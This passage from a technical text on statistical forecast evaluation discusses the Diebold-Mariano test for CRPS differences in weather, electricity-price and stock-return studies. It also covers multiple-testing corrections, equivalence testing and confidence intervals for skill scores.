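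The test accounts for sampling variation across days but not across stations. Every daily differential is an average over the same 30 stations, and the ranking of the methods might change with a different 30, especially where one mountain station has a large effect on the average. Repeating the comparison with several random divisions of the stations would show how much the choice matters.

In electricity forecasting, Lettner and colleagues compared two pretrained models, Moirai and ChronosX, with two models trained only on electricity data. They used the Diebold-Mariano test only to choose input variables, on data from 2023. They tested CRPS differences for only one model, NHITS+QRA, which uses quantile regressions to turn a neural network's point forecasts into distributions. For the other three they used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several outcomes at once.

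Three of the five groups of additional inputs passed the test for NHITS+QRA. On the 2024 data, the mean CRPS was 16.87 euros per megawatt-hour with prices and calendar information alone, and 16.27, 16.06 and 15.98 with the three groups. Scoring the chosen inputs on a new year is good practice because the 2023 data had already influenced the choice.

Their lag rule is n^(1/4), but the description leaves open whether n counts days or hours. The lag would be 4 for 365 daily differences and 9 for 8,760 hourly differences. A lag of 9 is too short when the model predicts 24 hourly prices at a time.

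In the stock-return study, Alswaidan and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market moves between three unobserved regimes, each with its own distribution of returns. They fitted it to data up to 3 January 2024, simulated 1,000 paths for the next 572 trading days, and scored each day's 1,000 simulated values with the corrected (fair) CRPS estimate. The simulations don't use the returns observed during those 572 days, so the forecast horizon grows from 1 day to 572 and the forecast distribution is almost the same every day. The test therefore compares long-run distributions of returns and can't show which model would forecast the next day's return better. It also prevents GARCH, a model in which volatility depends on recent returns, from using the returns observed during the test period.

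The fixed distributions also affect the choice of lag. If two of them differ mainly in spread, the differential depends on the size of the day's return. Large returns cluster, and Alswaidan and colleagues stress that the autocorrelation of absolute returns fades slowly, measuring it over 252 days. In that case a Bartlett bandwidth of 8 is probably too short and the standard error too small. This can't explain why the other differences were not significant, but it casts some doubt on the only significant one they found, which was against a benchmark that draws independent normal returns.

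### Many tests at once

The weather study compares each of five methods with the same neural network at two groups of stations, with two sets of inputs and for two weather variables. With six tests of the combined forecasts, this makes 46 one-sided tests of CRPS differences at the 5% level. Another 80 tests compare absolute and squared errors. If the methods were equally accurate in all 46 CRPS comparisons, 2.3 of the tests would be significant on average. Lakatos doesn't correct for multiple testing.

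The large differences would probably survive a correction. For instance, fitting a separate regression at each station lowered the CRPS at the training stations by 14.7%. The transformer's 0.4% gain is much more doubtful. The tests also share the neural network as a baseline, so if it happened to forecast poorly that year, all its competitors would look better. The seven significant results among the ten temperature comparisons with the smaller set of inputs are therefore not independent evidence.

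The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Krüger and Plett apply to their eight horizons. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%, however the tests depend on each other. After this correction, the error-based intervals were still significantly better under the Newey-West version of the test for growth at the three shortest horizons and for inflation at four of the five shortest.

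The Bonferroni correction relies on accurate p-values far out in the tail, where small samples distort them most. With eight tests, a raw p-value must be below 0.00625, which requires a statistic of 2.73 under the normal distribution but 5.26 under a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. If the variance estimate were as noisy as the cosine estimator and the user kept the normal critical value, each test would falsely reject about 5% of the time instead of the intended 0.625%, which largely defeats the correction.

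The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, which suits a study that screens many stations. Suppose eight tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.015, 0.030, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. At the 5% level, Bonferroni rejects only the first two. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05i/8 and rejects every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. Here that is the fifth, with a p-value of 0.030 and a limit of 0.031, so the procedure rejects the first five. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence, and positive dependence is plausible for neighbouring stations. Alswaidan and colleagues use this procedure for their tests of risk forecasts.

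A single test on scores averaged across horizons avoids the problem but assesses only the overall difference. In the survey study, the growth differences were clearest at short horizons, while the test on averaged scores was borderline. This is probably because long horizons, which have larger errors and intervals, dominate the average.

Tests used to select a model's inputs need the same care. Lettner and colleagues tried five groups of inputs for each of four models without correcting for multiple tests. They say they carried over to the 2024 data only the groups that had made a significant difference in 2023. For Moirai, three groups had made a significant difference under the energy score. Its CRPS in 2024 rose from 14.22 without them to between 18.39 and 18.97 with them. The description doesn't make clear whether the 2023 differences were improvements, but if they were, they did not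 last into 2024.

### Reading a non-rejection

Alswaidan and colleagues call four variants of their model "statistically indistinguishable" because the variants' mean CRPS values, from 1.0393 to 1.0432, did not differ significantly. The phrase accurately describes the test result, but a reader may take it to mean that the variants are equally good, which a non-significant result can't establish.

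Simulation noise alone limits the differences the test can detect here. Each daily CRPS comes from 1,000 random draws. Assuming normal returns and independent draws for each model, this noise gives the difference between two models' 572-day means a standard deviation of about 0.002. Three of the four variants differ by 0.0005 or less, so another set of random draws could easily reverse their order.

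The bound on d_t also limits the difference in expected CRPS between such models to twice the area between their distribution functions. When the forecast distributions hardly change from day to day, a user can calculate that area from the simulations. If the area is small, the models' expected CRPS must be nearly equal, and no test is needed to show it.

For ordinary forecasts, the user can test for equivalence by choosing a margin in advance, such as 2% of the benchmark's mean CRPS. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the expected differential lies between minus and plus the margin, the data support equivalence at the 5% level. In the earlier example with 400 temperature forecasts, the 90% interval runs from −0.086 to −0.004 and the margin is 0.018. The interval extends beyond the margin, so the data don't support equivalence, and the difference isn't significant in the two-sided 5%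 test either.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the two methods really were equally accurate, an 80% chance of success would take about

$$n\approx(1.645+1.28)^2\,\frac{\omega^2}{\delta^2}=8.56\,\frac{\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases, where δ is the margin. With ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.018, as in the example, that is about 6,600 days, or 18 years of daily forecasts.

A nonsignificant result is harder to interpret when the test is one-sided. In the weather study, an asterisk marks a significant improvement over the neural network. The regression fitted at each station has no asterisk for temperature at stations left out of training, where its CRPS was 4.5% higher than the network's, or for wind, where it was 27% higher. Reading a missing asterisk as "no difference" would be badly wrong for the wind forecasts. Reporting the sign of the difference and a two-sided p-value would prevent this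 misreading.

Lettner and colleagues ran no tests on their main comparisons but interpreted them more cautiously. Because they trained each model only once, they did not name a winner where the mean CRPS differed by less than about 0.5. After training on neighbouring markets and a small German sample, NHITS+QRA scored 13.60 and ChronosX 13.64, which they call parity. They suggest that repeated training runs or Diebold-Mariano tests on the 2024 data would establish the rankings.

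The Diebold-Mariano test accounts for chance variation in the days of the evaluation period, given the forecasts that each model issued. It doesn't account for the different forecasts that the same network would issue if it were trained again from a different random start. A comparison of training methods needs to account for both sources of variation. Lakatos reduced the effect of the random start by fitting the neural networks ten times and averaging the scores.

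If the daily CRPS differences between two electricity models had a long-run standard deviation of 3 euros, it would take about 280 days of data to detect a true difference of 0.5 euros with 80% power, and about 44,000 days to detect one of 0.04 euros.

### Confidence intervals for relative scores

Applied studies often report a skill score, the percentage by which a method lowers the mean CRPS of a benchmark:

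$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\bar S_F}{\bar S_G},$$

where the numerator and denominator are the mean CRPS of F and G. For growth one quarter ahead, the model with changing parameters has a skill of 1 − 0.292/0.330 = 11.5%. A percentage is easier to judge than a difference in degrees or euros, but a skill score with an asterisk doesn't show how precise the percentage is.

The Diebold-Mariano test can supply an interval. Let r be a candidate value for the ratio of the two expected scores, and form the series

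$$d_t(r)=\mathrm{CRPS}(F_t,y_t)-r\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G_t,y_t).$$

If r is the true ratio, this series has expected value zero, so the usual test applies to it. The values of r that a two-sided 5% test does not reject form a 95% confidence interval for the ratio, a construction known as Fieller's method. Subtracting these values from 1 gives the interval for the skill. When r = 1, the series is the ordinary differential, so the interval for the skill contains zero exactly when the ordinary test does not reject.

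In large samples, the interval is approximately

$$\text{skill}\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\omega_r}{\sqrt n\,\bar S_G},$$

where ω̂_r² is the estimated long-run variance of d_t(r) at the observed ratio r. When the skill is small, dividing the ordinary interval for the mean differential by the benchmark's mean score gives nearly the same answer. The 400 temperature forecasts have a skill of 5%, with an interval from −0.4% to 10.4%. For US growth one quarter ahead, a p-value of 0.06 would mean an interval from about −0.5% to 23.5%, while a p-value of 0.005 would mean one from about 3.5% to 19.5%.

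The shortcut can fail when the skill is large. Suppose F and G have mean CRPS values of 0.5 and 1.0 over 100 cases, with long-run standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 and a long-run correlation of 0.8 between their scores. The shortcut gives a skill of 50% plus or minus 13 points, but the correct margin is about 6 points. The correct margin is smaller because the two scores tend to rise and fall in proportion, so their ratio is much more stable than their difference.

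The ratio needs a stronger assumption than the difference. A component that both scores share, such as a rise in the unpredictability of the weather, cancels from the ordinary differential but only partly from d_t(r) when r differs from 1. The fraction that remains equals the skill. This is usually harmless at a skill of 5%, but at 50% a trend in the difficulty of forecasting can make the interval misleading.

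Users should also avoid computing a ratio of scores for each case and averaging the ratios. Suppose forecast F scores 0.2 on one day and 1.0 on the next, while the benchmark G scores 0.1 and 2.0. The mean scores are 0.60 for F and 1.05 for G, which favour F. The daily ratios of F's score to G's are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 favours G. Dividing by G's score gives more weight to days when G did well. Because this weighting depends on the outcome, the average ratio is not a proper score, even though the CRPS is.

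When a study reports many skill scores, the intervals need the same correction as the tests. For eight comparisons, replacing 1.96 with 2.73 gives at least a 95% chance, in large samples, that all eight intervals contain their true values. The interval for the temperature example would then run from about −2.6% to 12.6%.
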